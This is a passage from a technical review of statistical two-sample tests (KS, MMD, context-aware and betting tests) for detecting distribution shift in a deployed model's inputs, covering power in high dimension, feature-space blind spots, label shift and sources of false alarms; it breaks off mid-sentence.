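The Bonferroni correction increases the required batch size relatively little. Going from one feature to 2,048 triples it, which is about the same increase as when the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Adding features is therefore mostly harmless if one of them shifts a lot, but it requires many more samples if the shift in each feature shrinks as their number grows.

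### How a projection dilutes a shift

To see how large this second effect can be, let P be the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image. Let Q be the same distribution with its mean moved by a distance of 1. The reference sample is very large and alpha is 0.05.

If the operator knows the direction of the shift, projecting the inputs onto it reduces the problem to distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(1, 1). The gap between them is 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.383, and a batch of about 13 is enough. A direction drawn at random is almost perpendicular to the shift, whose typical length along it is 1/√3072 = 0.018. The gap is then 0.0072, and the batch must hold about 36,000 inputs. For small shifts, the batch required with a random direction grows in proportion to the dimension.

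By contrast, a change of scale in all coordinates is equally detectable in every direction. If Q has standard deviation 0.8 in every coordinate, its projection onto any direction is N(0, 0.64). The gap is therefore always 0.054, and a batch of about 640 is enough to detect it in 10 dimensions or in 10,000.

Projection still discards most of the evidence for a change of scale. In 3,072 dimensions, the average squared value of a single input is about 1 under P, with a standard deviation of 0.026, and about 0.64 under Q, so one input is enough to detect the change. The change looks easy to find after projection because the original shift is very large.

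### Estimating a distance and testing whether it is zero

Reddi and colleagues argue that high dimension is a problem for MMD too, contrary to what many of its users believed. Those users relied on a theorem that the error of the MMD estimate shrinks as 1/√n, regardless of the number of dimensions. Reddi and colleagues accept the theorem, but a test has to determine whether MMD is zero, and a small estimation error isn't enough for that if the true MMD is even smaller.

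They trace the confusion to the familiar problem of a normal distribution with unknown mean, where estimating the mean from a sample is harder than testing whether it is zero. For MMD, estimation is the easier problem. If the true MMD² is 0.0001, an estimator that always returned zero would have a very small error, but a test based on it would have no power.

Simulations had not settled the matter because their results depend on how the shift changes as dimensions are added. Suppose P is centred at the origin and, in one dimension, Q is centred at 1. In d dimensions, Q could be centred at (1, 0, …, 0) or at (1, 1, …, 1), and both look like natural extensions. Reddi and colleagues found both choices, neither of them justified, in two 2012 papers by Arthur Gretton and colleagues. As the dimension grew, power fell fast with the first choice but hardly fell with the second.

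They propose holding the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence constant as the dimension d grows. This is the average, over inputs from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. It measures how much evidence each input supplies to someone who knows both distributions. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² in every direction and means a distance ‖δ‖ apart, it equals ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). With σ = 1, the shift (1, 0, …, 0) has a KL divergence of ½ whatever the dimension, so it is a "fair" alternative. The shift (1, 1, …, 1) has a divergence of d/2, so each added dimension makes the problem easier. The change of scale above has a divergence of about 132, compared with ½ for the shift in mean.

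At every bandwidth tested, MMD's power against fair alternatives fell as dimension increased. This held for normal distributions with different means, Laplace distributions with different means, and normal distributions that differed only in the variance of one coordinate (4 versus 1).

For the normal means, they also derived an approximation:

MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (γ² (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1))

The median rule sets the bandwidth γ to roughly σ√d. The denominator is then about σ²(d + 2)e, so MMD² shrinks as 1/d while the KL divergence stays the same. No other bandwidth improves on that rate, and a bandwidth that stays fixed as d grows is far worse. With ‖δ‖ = σ = 1 and d = 100, MMD² is about 0.004 under the median rule and about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ at γ = 1.

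A similar approximation shows why the median rule did worse on Laplace distributions. With a Laplace kernel in 100 dimensions, MMD² is 0.0000036 with γ = √d and 0.0019 with γ = d, about 500 times as large.

The noise in the MMD² estimate may shrink along with MMD² itself, so a smaller MMD² does not by itself prove that the test loses power. Reddi and colleagues showed the loss in simulations and left a formal treatment to later work.

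### The power of MMD against a shift in mean

Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, supplied that treatment for distributions that differ only in their means. Let both samples have n inputs, let every coordinate have variance σ² and no correlation with the others, and write Ψ = ‖δ‖/σ for the size of the shift relative to the noise. For large n and d, the power is approximately

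Φ( −z √d/√(d + nΨ²) + nΨ²/√(8d + 8nΨ²) )

where z is the normal threshold for alpha, 1.645 at 0.05. When nΨ² is small compared with d, this simplifies to Φ(nΨ²/√(8d) − z). To keep the power constant, n then has to grow as √d.

The following values come from the full formula with Ψ = 1, which is a fair alternative.

| Dimension | Power with 100 inputs in each sample | Inputs in each sample for 90% power |
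|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 41 |
| 100 | 91% | 98 |
| 1,000 | 31% | 277 |
| 3,072 | 16% | 474 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 843 |

A tester who knew the direction of the shift could project onto it and reach 90% power with 18 inputs in each sample, in any dimension.

Other tests share this decline in power. For normal distributions with equal variance in all directions, Ramdas and colleagues prove that no test that keeps its false alarm rate can guarantee more power than MMD over all possible directions of the shift. Power is lost because the direction is unknown. Tests designed only for differences in mean have the same power as MMD in this setting, so MMD's ability to detect other kinds of shift does not reduce its power here.

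The proofs require a larger bandwidth than the median rule gives. In their simulations the median rule did as well as larger bandwidths, and they conjecture that the formula also holds for it.

The formula also gives the number of extra samples that faster versions of MMD need. Splitting the data into B blocks and averaging MMD over them raises the required sample size by a factor of √B when the shift is weak. The extreme version uses blocks of two inputs from each sample and takes time linear in n. In 3,072 dimensions with Ψ = 1, it needs about 210,000 inputs in each sample for 90% power, while the full statistic needs 474. At those sizes, the linear version computes about 420,000 similarities and the full statistic about 450,000. The linear version therefore saves almost no computation at equal power, and it makes sense only when data are plentiful.

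The next table compares KS tests and MMD on the same shift of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions. It gives the batch size needed for roughly even odds of detection with a very large reference sample. In the first three rows, the true gap equals the threshold. The fourth row and the second entry for separate coordinates are rougher because they also include the probability that one of many weakly shifted features crosses its threshold by chance.

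| Test | Shift in a single coordinate | Shift spread evenly over all coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| KS along the true direction | 13 | 13 |
| KS on each coordinate, with Bonferroni | 40 | 3,000 |
| KS on one typical random direction | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| KS on 1,000 random directions, with Bonferroni | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| MMD with a large enough bandwidth | 130 | 130 |

Separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction detect a shift better than MMD when only one feature changes, because the combined result depends on the most extreme feature. When the shift is spread thinly across many features, MMD does much better because it adds up the small differences.

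Jiang and colleagues average KS statistics over random directions, which also adds them up. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) calls this average the "sliced KS" and also defines a "mean KS" over coordinates. *Non Parametric Statistics of Dynamic Networks with distinguishable nodes* (2014) instead records whether a KS test rejects in each of many random directions, and combines the results to raise power.

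### Differences other than a shift in mean

In high dimension, the distances between pairs of points become nearly equal. For two independent inputs from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, the distance averages about 44.7, with a standard deviation of about 1. A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance and is nearly linear over such a narrow range, so the statistic loses most of the information that distinguishes one pair from another.

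Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, studied the energy distance, a relative of MMD that uses the Euclidean distance between points in place of a kernel. They showed that when the dimension grows and the sample size stays fixed, the energy distance detects only a difference in means or in total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all coordinates.

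A shift in correlation alone changes neither the means nor the variances of the features. MMD with a Gaussian kernel detected a change in correlation from 0 to 0.8 between two features, but if many features are correlated in this way, a test on a small batch may have almost no power. To address this, Chakraborty and Zhang propose a new distance between points, built from distances within small groups of coordinates. Their test can detect differences in the distributions of those groups, and its computation time grows linearly with the dimension.

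With more data, a kernel test can detect differences beyond the means. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026), in its review of earlier results, credits Yan and Zhang (2023) with working out which moments the test can detect, depending on the kernel and on how fast the sample grows relative to the dimension. Differences in means become detectable first, then variances and correlations, then higher-order moments.

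For differences of arbitrary shape, the number of samples needed grows much faster than √d. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) cites the rate that MMD-type permutation tests attain. The smallest detectable distance between two densities shrinks as n^(−2s/(4s + d)), where s is roughly the number of derivatives the densities have. If s = 2, detecting a difference half as large takes about 5 times as much data in one dimension, 23 times as much in 10 dimensions and 1,024 times as much in 32. These figures are for the worst case over all smooth differences, and a shift in mean is much easier to detect than that.

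### When fewer dimensions restore power

Both results suggest testing in a space of few dimensions, but reducing the dimension helps only if it preserves enough of the shift, an amount we can calculate with the formula of Ramdas and colleagues. For example, the shift of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions requires 474 inputs in each sample for 90% power. We could replace those raw inputs with 32 uncorrelated features of variance 1.

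If the features keep the whole shift, 62 inputs in each sample are enough. Projections onto 32 random directions keep on average 1% of the squared length of the shift, which raises the requirement to about 5,900. Features that keep less than about 13% of the squared length require larger samples than the raw inputs do, even though they have almost a hundred times fewer dimensions.

The number of samples a test needs depends on the length of the shift relative to the spread of the features. A network can therefore help by preserving the shift or by suppressing unrelated variation. If it discards the shift entirely, no batch is large enough to detect it.

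Some sets of images vary in only a few dimensions, however many pixels each image has. Photographs of one object turning about an axis, for example, form a curve in pixel space, because a single angle determines each image. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that the power of a kernel test on such data depends on the dimension of the curve or surface, not on the number of pixels. They point out that the negative results on MMD do not consider this structure. In their experiments with transformed images, power held up as they raised the resolution.

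Their theorem allows some noise around the surface, as long as its standard deviation in each pixel is below a constant times γ/√D, where D here is the number of pixels. With 3,072 pixels, γ/√D is about 1/55 of the bandwidth. The calculations above give a different answer because they use full normal noise in every dimension, which far exceeds this limit.

The right bandwidth changes as well. On handwritten digits, Cheng and Xie got better results with bandwidths much smaller than the median rule gives. With a small bandwidth, the test compares nearby points on the surface, where local differences in density appear. For shifts in mean, Ramdas and colleagues found no reason to go below the median rule's bandwidth.

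An operator seldom knows the dimension of such a surface. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) runs one test for each candidate dimension with a Bonferroni correction, and proves that the combined test has the same detection rate as if the dimension were known.

### Searching for the direction of the shift

Another approach looks for the informative direction in the data. Paik, Celentano and colleagues (2023), in *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks*, generalise the KS test by taking the largest gap over all directions. The maximising function has the form of a single neuron, so they search for it with the usual tools for training networks. They expect the test to be most sensitive when P and Q differ in only a few directions, and prove that for any fixed difference its power tends to 1 as the sample sizes grow.

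The search needs enough data relative to the dimension. If two samples in d dimensions contain at most d + 1 points in total, a flat boundary can almost always separate them perfectly, however the points are labelled. With two samples of 1,000 in 3,072 dimensions, the largest KS gap is 1 for the true labels and for every shuffled version, so a permutation test always returns a p-value of 1. The same samples don't have this problem with 32 features. Paik and colleagues define versions that replace the jump at the boundary with a ramp or a higher power, which also avoids the problem.

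Several recent methods restrict the search for a difference between the samples. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) trains a network to find a projection and can limit that projection to a few coordinates, because differences in high dimension often lie in a small subset of them. Errors in the learned projection barely affect the false alarm rate, but they lower the power. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) splits MMD into components and keeps only those that can be estimated well from the samples.

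MMD compares only the average positions of the two samples in the kernel's feature space. Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, also compare their covariances, and report large gains in power for weak shifts in high dimension.

Learning a statistic uses up some of the samples, because the data are split between learning and testing. English, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, measured the effect on a problem with only 10 dimensions. P and Q each mix two normal clusters with the same centres. The first two coordinates are uncorrelated within each cluster of P, but in Q their correlation is 0.5 in one cluster and −0.5 in the other. Every method received the same total number of inputs. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected the difference at a significance level of 0.05.

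| Test | 1,000 inputs from each distribution | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with the learned kernel of Liu and colleagues | 15% | 28% | 31% |
| MMD over many fixed kernels, without splitting the data | 12% | 30% | 70% |
| English and colleagues' test (one of four versions) | 24% | 68% | 95% |

English and colleagues train a separate denoising network on half of each sample, then compare how well the two networks restore held-out inputs. Even their test needed thousands of inputs to detect the difference reliably in 10 dimensions, so a test on few features may still need a large batch. The combination of fixed kernels overtook the learned kernel once the samples were large, probably partly because the combination used all the data for testing.

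A frozen network avoids this drawback, but Liu and colleagues warn that the approach depends entirely on whether features learned for one task respond to an unrelated shift, which can be hard to know in general. There is little theory to guide the choice. *MiniMMD* (2026), a study of MMD for sampling and inference, describes the general theory of kernels that adapt to the data as "largely undeveloped".

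## What a feature space keeps and what it loses

If P = Q, any fixed function of the inputs has the same distribution under both. The probability that a feature f(x) is in a set S is the probability that x is one of the inputs that f maps into S, which is the same under P and Q. Testing features instead of inputs therefore does not add false alarms, even if the network is inaccurate or untrained. The operator must fix the network and the layer before the batch arrives, because picking the layer with the smallest p-value afterwards is multiple testing.

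Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) note in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that equal feature distributions imply only that P and Q assign the same probability to each set of the form "all inputs whose features fall in S". P and Q can still differ in how they divide probability among inputs that share the same features.

### A shift that no batch size reveals

Let P be N(0, 1), let the feature be f(x) = |x|, and let Q be the distribution of f(x) when x is drawn from P. Half the values from P are negative and none from Q are, so the two distribution functions differ by 0.5 at zero. With a very large reference sample, a KS test on the raw values at alpha = 0.05 rejects every batch of seven or more inputs from Q. But the feature has the same distribution under P and Q, so a test on it rejects only 5% of batches from Q, whatever their size.

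This shift is large by the previous section's measure. The density of Q is twice that of P wherever Q has any probability, so the KL divergence of Q from P is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a one-standard-deviation shift in mean. Taking absolute values reduces the divergence to 0.

An operator who reduces each input to its log-likelihood discards the sign in the same way, even under a perfect generative model, because the logarithm of the N(0, 1) density is −x²/2 minus a constant and so depends only on |x|. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) show in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, in general, if Q only moves probability between inputs that have equal density under P, the log-likelihoods have the same distribution whether the inputs come from P or Q.

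Averaging the log-likelihoods over the batch discards still more information. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues uses only this average. For N(0, 1), the value x = 1 has exactly the expected negative log-likelihood, so the test finds no evidence of a shift in a batch of a thousand 1s. A KS test on the thousand log-likelihoods would easily reject the batch. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that their test detects a fixed shift in large enough batches unless batches typical of Q are also typical of the model, as they are in this example.

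### Invertible maps

A flow model maps each input to a latent code and can map the code back, so different input distributions always give different code distributions. Jiang and colleagues point out that a smooth map with a smooth inverse also preserves the KL divergence between P and Q. Such a map stretches or squeezes space around each point, which divides the density there by some factor. The factor is the same for P and Q, so it cancels in the ratio of their densities. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of that ratio, so it stays the same.

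A flow therefore adds no information. Any test on the codes is also a test on the inputs, with the flow as its first step. What changes is which of the usual tests are powerful, because KS gaps on separate features or projections and MMD are generally not preserved. (The exception is a single feature, whose KS gap survives any continuous invertible map.)

A rotation is enough to show this for the KS test. KS tests on the two original coordinates cannot detect the earlier shift in correlation from 0 to 0.8. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns the diagonal direction into a coordinate, and the tests then have a roughly 50% chance of detecting the shift with a batch of about 64, using a Bonferroni correction for two features.

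The example for MMD is the earlier shift of length 1 in one of 3,072 coordinates. The table applies the approximation of Ramdas and colleagues to maps that multiply every coordinate except the shifted one by a constant. The KL divergence stays at 0.5 for all of these maps.

| Other coordinates | Inputs in each sample for 90% power |
|---|---|
| Halved | 130 |
| Unchanged | 474 |
| Doubled | 1,850 |

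A flow is trained to turn P into a standard normal distribution, without using Q. If the flow only rescales directions, it enlarges shifts in directions where P varies little and shrinks shifts in directions where P varies a lot. Whether this helps the test depends on the shift.

### When a classifier's output is enough

If we assume label shift, a feature map can discard almost everything about an input and still keep what the test needs. Under label shift, which Lipton and colleagues study, the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class keep their distribution. Their example is a pneumonia detector trained on last year's chest X-rays. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but an X-ray of pneumonia looks the same as before.

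Let C be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier predicts class i for an input of class j. Under label shift, C is the same for P and Q because the predictions depend only on the input. The proportions of the predicted classes are C times the proportions of the true classes. If C is invertible, equal proportions of predicted classes imply equal proportions of true classes, and therefore P = Q. Comparing the proportions of predicted classes is therefore enough, however many pixels the images have. The theorem also requires that every class in the batch occurred in the original distribution.

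The classifier need not be accurate, since even one that always labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats has an invertible confusion matrix. But accuracy affects the test's power. Suppose a pneumonia detector flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged patients rises only from 17% to 24%. Detecting this takes roughly three times as many patients as comparing true diagnoses would. If the detector flagged half of each group, its matrix would have no inverse, and the share of flagged patients would stay at half regardless of how many were sick.

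Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier whose confusion matrix has the largest smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from having no inverse. An operator can estimate this value from labelled reference data before any batch arrives. A common problem is that the classifier never predicts some rare class, which leaves a row of zeros in the matrix. Using the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted class often solves this, and the operator can also merge classes.

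The guarantee holds only under label shift. Suppose that the share of sick patients doubles from 10% to 20% while a new scanner reduces the detection rate from 80% to 45%, and the false positive rate stays at 10%. The detector now flags 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 17% of patients, the same share as before. A test on its predictions has no power to detect this shift, even though the detector now misses more than half of the sick patients. The predicted probabilities might still reveal the change, but this is not guaranteed.

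An operator can partly check the assumption. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's output, resample the reference images to match them, and test again on image features. If a difference remains, they conclude that the images themselves have changed. Lipton and colleagues propose a similar check that uses weights instead of resampling. In the scanner example the estimated proportions would not change, so detecting the shift would depend entirely on the second test and its features.

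### Every statistic that merges inputs has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that any statistic computed from a single input has alternatives it cannot detect, as long as it gives the same value to inputs that could be told apart. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the result by constructing two such alternatives, which the statistic cannot tell from P or from each other. Their construction has four steps:

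1. Group the inputs by their value of the statistic.
2. Split each group into two parts, A and B, that both have positive probability under P.
3. For the first alternative, multiply the probability of A by a constant λ between 0 and 1, then rescale the group so that its total probability is what it was.
4. For the second alternative, do the same to B instead.

The total probability of each group never changes, so the statistic has the same distribution under all three. Any rule that uses only the statistic rejects equally often under each, so its power equals its false alarm rate.

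With |x| as the statistic, each group is a pair such as 1.3 and −1.3. Let A be the positive value, B the negative one and λ = ½. Half of all values are positive under P, a third under the first alternative and two thirds under the second. The Q of the earlier example is the extreme case in which B has zero probability.

The theorem concerns single inputs, but it extends to batches of independent inputs. If one input's statistic has the same distribution under P and Q, so does a list of a thousand such statistics, and no KS or MMD test on the list can have power above alpha. The same argument applies when the statistic is a vector of features. Jaziri and colleagues address this by computing many statistics for each input from a diffusion model's errors when it removes noise at several levels. This shrinks the groups of inputs that share the same values, but some shifts remain undetectable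 unless the statistics together determine the input.

MMD on the raw inputs, with a characteristic kernel, can detect the constructed shift, though it often needs an impractically large batch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a detector can be judged only against a stated family of shifts.

### Whether such shifts happen by chance

Rabanser and colleagues write that shifts which leave the features unchanged are "trivial to construct", but they speculate that without an adversary such shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely". They do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

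A shift in the inputs seems unlikely to leave the distribution of features exactly unchanged. The gains and losses in probability would have to cancel within every group of inputs that share the same features, and there is no reason to expect that from a shift with an ordinary cause. Experiments give some support too, since a test on softmax outputs detected rotated images and strong noise, neither of which is a label shift.

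But a shift can go undetected even if the features preserve some of it. If the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of one feature is 0.01, a KS test needs about 18,000 inputs for even odds of detecting it. With batches of a few hundred, the test would flag the shift barely more often than it flags unshifted data.

Training often creates blind spots, so they need not be coincidences. Many image classifiers are trained on randomly mirrored pictures, which teaches the network to give a picture and its mirror image nearly the same features. If a software update then mirrors every picture from a camera, the features hardly change. This is like the |x| example, with mirroring in place of the change of sign.

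Roschewitz and colleagues found that tests on a classifier's output can miss a shift almost completely, even when no adversary designed it. They changed the proportion of women among patients with chest X-rays and ran KS tests on the output of a pneumonia classifier. The tests detected fewer than 5% of these shifts, no better than the false alarm rate that alpha = 0.05 allows. Changes in the mix of patients are ordinary in a hospital, so I find the word "exceedingly" hard to defend for classifier outputs.

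Rabanser and colleagues included adversarial images, which they had altered to change the classifier's predictions, and the softmax test often detected them. This result is no evidence that the test would detect an attacker who is trying to avoid it, because such an attacker would aim to supply inputs whose features are distributed like those of the reference sample.

### Which layer to test

In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer is a function of the one before it, so information that one layer discards is missing from all later layers. A shift that doesn't change the distribution of one layer's features therefore can't change the distribution of any later layer's features. Softmax discards a little more information, since adding the same number to all its input scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, and keeping only the predicted class discards much more. Early layers keep the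 most information, but they usually have far more dimensions and also keep variation unrelated to the shift.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) observes that the pointwise detection methods of its time essentially relied on the penultimate layer, and proposes using an earlier layer instead.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is the training objective, which rewards only features that help separate the training classes. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on the distance from each picture's features to the nearest class reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because dog features overlapped heavily with cat features.

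If a batch contains only dogs, most of them land among the cats, but a group-level test would detect that the airplanes and trucks are missing. If dogs replace only the cats, one for one, that gap disappears, and the test has to detect the small difference between dog and cat features. The unchanged two thirds of the batch dilute this difference, which alone makes the required batch about nine times as large.

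Li and colleagues also estimated how much information the features of four larger networks had lost. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on features of both original and shifted images, which no real detector could do. The classifier still could not completely separate the harder shifted sets from the original images. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might make fewer errors on single inputs. This error also does not limit a group-level test, because two different distributions can overlap heavily and still be easy to tell apart from a few hundred inputs.

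Their other finding matters more for batches. Keeping only the feature directions that best revealed a given shift raised the AUROC of the distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for pictures of new object classes made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. No fixed choice of directions will therefore be best for every shift, and the operator does not know the shift in advance.

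A low score can come from a flawed benchmark rather than from information the features have lost. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one poor result to a benchmark whose "out-of-distribution" images included a class the network was trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Testing in more than one space avoids having to choose between them. Roschewitz and colleagues argue that a diagnostic model's features are skewed towards the diagnosis, so they take features from a separate encoder trained on images without labels. On mammograms from a changed mix of scanners, tests on features from trained encoders detected at least 80% of shifts with 250 exams, while tests on the classifier's output detected 25%. The output did better at detecting changes in how common a disease is. They therefore run both tests and apply a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values,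 one for each class and one for the encoder's features. With two classes, dividing alpha by three raises the KS threshold by only about 14%.

An encoder trained without labels can also miss some shifts. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured versions of one image, so a shift that resembles those alterations may barely change the features. The raw-input term in the learned kernel of Liu and colleagues lets the test detect such shifts as batches grow very large, but at realistic batch sizes the test's power still comes mostly from the features.

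## Sources of false alarms

A false alarm occurs when a test signals a shift but nothing of interest has changed. A test keeps its false alarm rate at alpha only if the reference represents P, the inputs are independent draws, and the operator runs the test once. Monitoring a deployed model often breaks one of these conditions, and sometimes several.

### Imperfect references

A KS test against an imperfect model of the feature distribution can reject large batches of unshifted data, as MMD did in the experiments of Bhumika K and colleagues. By the batch-size formula, if the model's distribution function for one feature is off by 0.05 at its worst point, a goodness-of-fit test at alpha = 0.05 has roughly even odds of rejecting an unshifted batch of 738 inputs. If it is off by 0.02, the batch size for the same odds is about 4,600.

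Jiang and colleagues say that their goodness-of-fit test on a flow's codes is questionable when the flow is poorly trained, even for unshifted inputs. They offer a two-sample version in which both samples pass through the same flow, so its errors affect them equally.

A network's reference inputs should be held out from its training, as Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) advise in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*. Suppose that a classifier gives a top probability above 0.99 to 95% of its training images but to only 85% of new images from the same distribution. Because of this gap of 0.1, a KS test at the 5% level that compares 184 unshifted inputs with the training images has roughly even odds of a false alarm.

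An operator who wants to keep the goodness-of-fit test can first check whether the model fits. Kurscheidt and Vergari, in *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing*, run their test for flows on held-out data. If the flow fits, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an operator can check this with a uniformity test. They also recalibrate the statistic to score single inputs, which works when the flow fits well enough.

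### Correlated inputs

A permutation test requires exchangeable inputs, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Consecutive video frames, one user's queries and one hospital's scans usually fail this requirement. Ten frames from the same second are nearly identical, so a batch of frames behaves like a much smaller batch of independent images, and its average varies more. Shuffling scatters the similar frames across both samples, which hides this extra variation and makes the threshold too low, causing false alarms.

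Suppose neighbouring values of a feature have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further step. The variance of the batch mean is then about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times its value for independent inputs. The table shows the effect on a two-sided test of the mean at alpha = 0.05, with a very large reference sample of independent inputs.

| Correlation between neighbours | Independent inputs equivalent to a batch of 1,000 | Actual false alarm rate |
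|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 667 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 53 | 65% |

A larger batch does not help, because the factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) stays the same. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) reports a similar problem when testing whether a series is uncorrelated. If the observations are uncorrelated but still dependent, the permutation test's error rate can be "shockingly different" from alpha even in the limit of infinite data.

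Grouped inputs also cause false alarms. If a batch has 200 scans, ten from each of 20 patients, and scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the batch gives about as much information as 36 independent scans. The same test then raises a false alarm 40% of the time.

One remedy is to shuffle whole blocks of neighbouring observations, which keeps most of the local dependence. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) proposes this method and reports that ordinary permutation rejected too often on autocorrelated sequences with no change. For scans, the natural block is all the scans from one patient. The number of blocks limits how small the p-value can be. With three patients in each sample, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two samples leaves the KS statistic and MMD unchanged, so the p-value cannot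 fall below 0.1. With four patients in each, it can reach 0.029. Keeping one scan per patient is simpler but discards data.

Researchers can overlook serial correlation as a cause of false alarms if they evaluate detectors on synthetic streams. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of drifting data, applied a standard test for serial correlation to three popular stream generators and found none in their features or labels. Every feature and the label were serially correlated in the real data sets it tested. A false alarm rate measured on those synthetic streams may therefore be much lower than the rate in practice.

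### A normal but narrow batch

A test can also raise a false alarm when a batch contains only part of the original distribution. Suppose a classifier separates ten equally common classes almost perfectly, and every image in a batch belongs to one class. The softmax output for that class is close to 1 for the whole batch but for only a tenth of the reference sample, so the KS statistic for that output is about 0.9. KS tests on the ten outputs, with a Bonferroni correction, reject a batch of just four such images.

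A test can correctly detect that a batch does not follow the reference distribution P, but the alarm is useless if the operator expects the mix of inputs to vary. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera whose reference images come from both day and night. An ordinary test would raise an alarm every night. Operators often respond by making the detector less sensitive, which also hides the changes they want to find.

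If the context is simply day or night, the operator can compare night images with night images. Cobb and Van Looveren generalise this to any context, such as the time, the weather or the model's own predictions. Their null hypothesis is that inputs with the same context have the same distribution in both samples, for every context that occurs in the batch. The test works as follows:

1. Record the context of every input in both samples, and set aside some of the batch's contexts, for example a quarter.
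2. For each context set aside, compute an MMD that gives weight only to inputs with similar contexts. Adjust the weights so that it does not matter how many inputs each sample has there.
3. Average these MMDs to get the test statistic.
4. Train a classifier to predict, from the context alone, the probability that an input belongs to the batch.
5. Relabel every input at random with its predicted probability, recompute the statistic, and repeat many times to get the p-value.

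Ordinary shuffling would not work in the last step. If the real batch has only night images, a shuffled batch would also have day images, so the comparison would again mix the change in context with any other changes.

In one simple experiment, the context follows N(0, 1) in the reference sample, and the feature follows N(c, 1) when the context is c. Even a slight narrowing of the batch's contexts left ordinary two-sample tests badly miscalibrated, while the context-aware test kept its false alarm rate at the intended level.

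The context-aware test also stayed calibrated on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, with the classes grouped into six broad categories. The context was a classifier's prediction, and the batch contained only images predicted to be in some of the six. A simpler method, which resamples the reference images to match the batch's contexts, was not calibrated because it has to estimate the density of the contexts in six dimensions.

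The context-aware test also had more power than ordinary MMD when the images changed within only one or two of the six categories. When three or more categories changed, the two tests did equally well.

The operator has to choose the context, which determines which changes the test will ignore. If the context is a pneumonia detector's prediction, the test is designed to ignore a doubling in the share of patients flagged as sick. To detect such a change, the operator has to test the predictions separately. The method also needs reference inputs for every context in the batch, so it cannot judge the first night images from a camera that has only daytime reference images.

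### One test a day

An operator who runs one test a day at alpha = 0.05 should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and the first is more likely than not to come within two weeks. A Bonferroni correction over 365 tests lowers the level to 0.00014 and limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but only for that year. Detecting the same KS gap at the lower level takes a batch 2.6 times as large.

The daily tests also share a reference sample. Suppose each test compares the mean of a feature with standard deviation 1 between 100 reference inputs and that day's 100 new inputs. By chance, about one reference sample in twenty has a mean at least 0.2 away from the true one. Such a sample causes false alarms on at least 22% of days for as long as it stays in use. The rate is 5% only on average over all the reference samples the operator might have drawn. With 10,000 reference inputs, an equally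 unlucky sample raises the rate only to 5.3%.

When a detector tests a sliding window after every input, two consecutive tests share n + w − 1 of their n + w inputs, where n is the number of reference inputs and w is the window size, so their results are highly correlated. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) found that detectors using the ordinary threshold at each step raised false alarms orders of magnitude less often than alpha suggests. Such a detector also misses shifts that it could find if its false alarm rate matched alpha. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, a study of e-commerce data, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) argue that this dependence makes the meaning of alpha less clear, so they report measured false alarm rates and detection delays instead.

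### Betting against the null hypothesis

Some tests remain valid however often the operator looks at the results. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, build one from an imaginary game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each round pairs one fresh reference input X with one new input Y. Before seeing them, the bettor chooses a function g with values between −½ and ½ and a stake λ between −1 and 1. The round multiplies the bettor's wealth by

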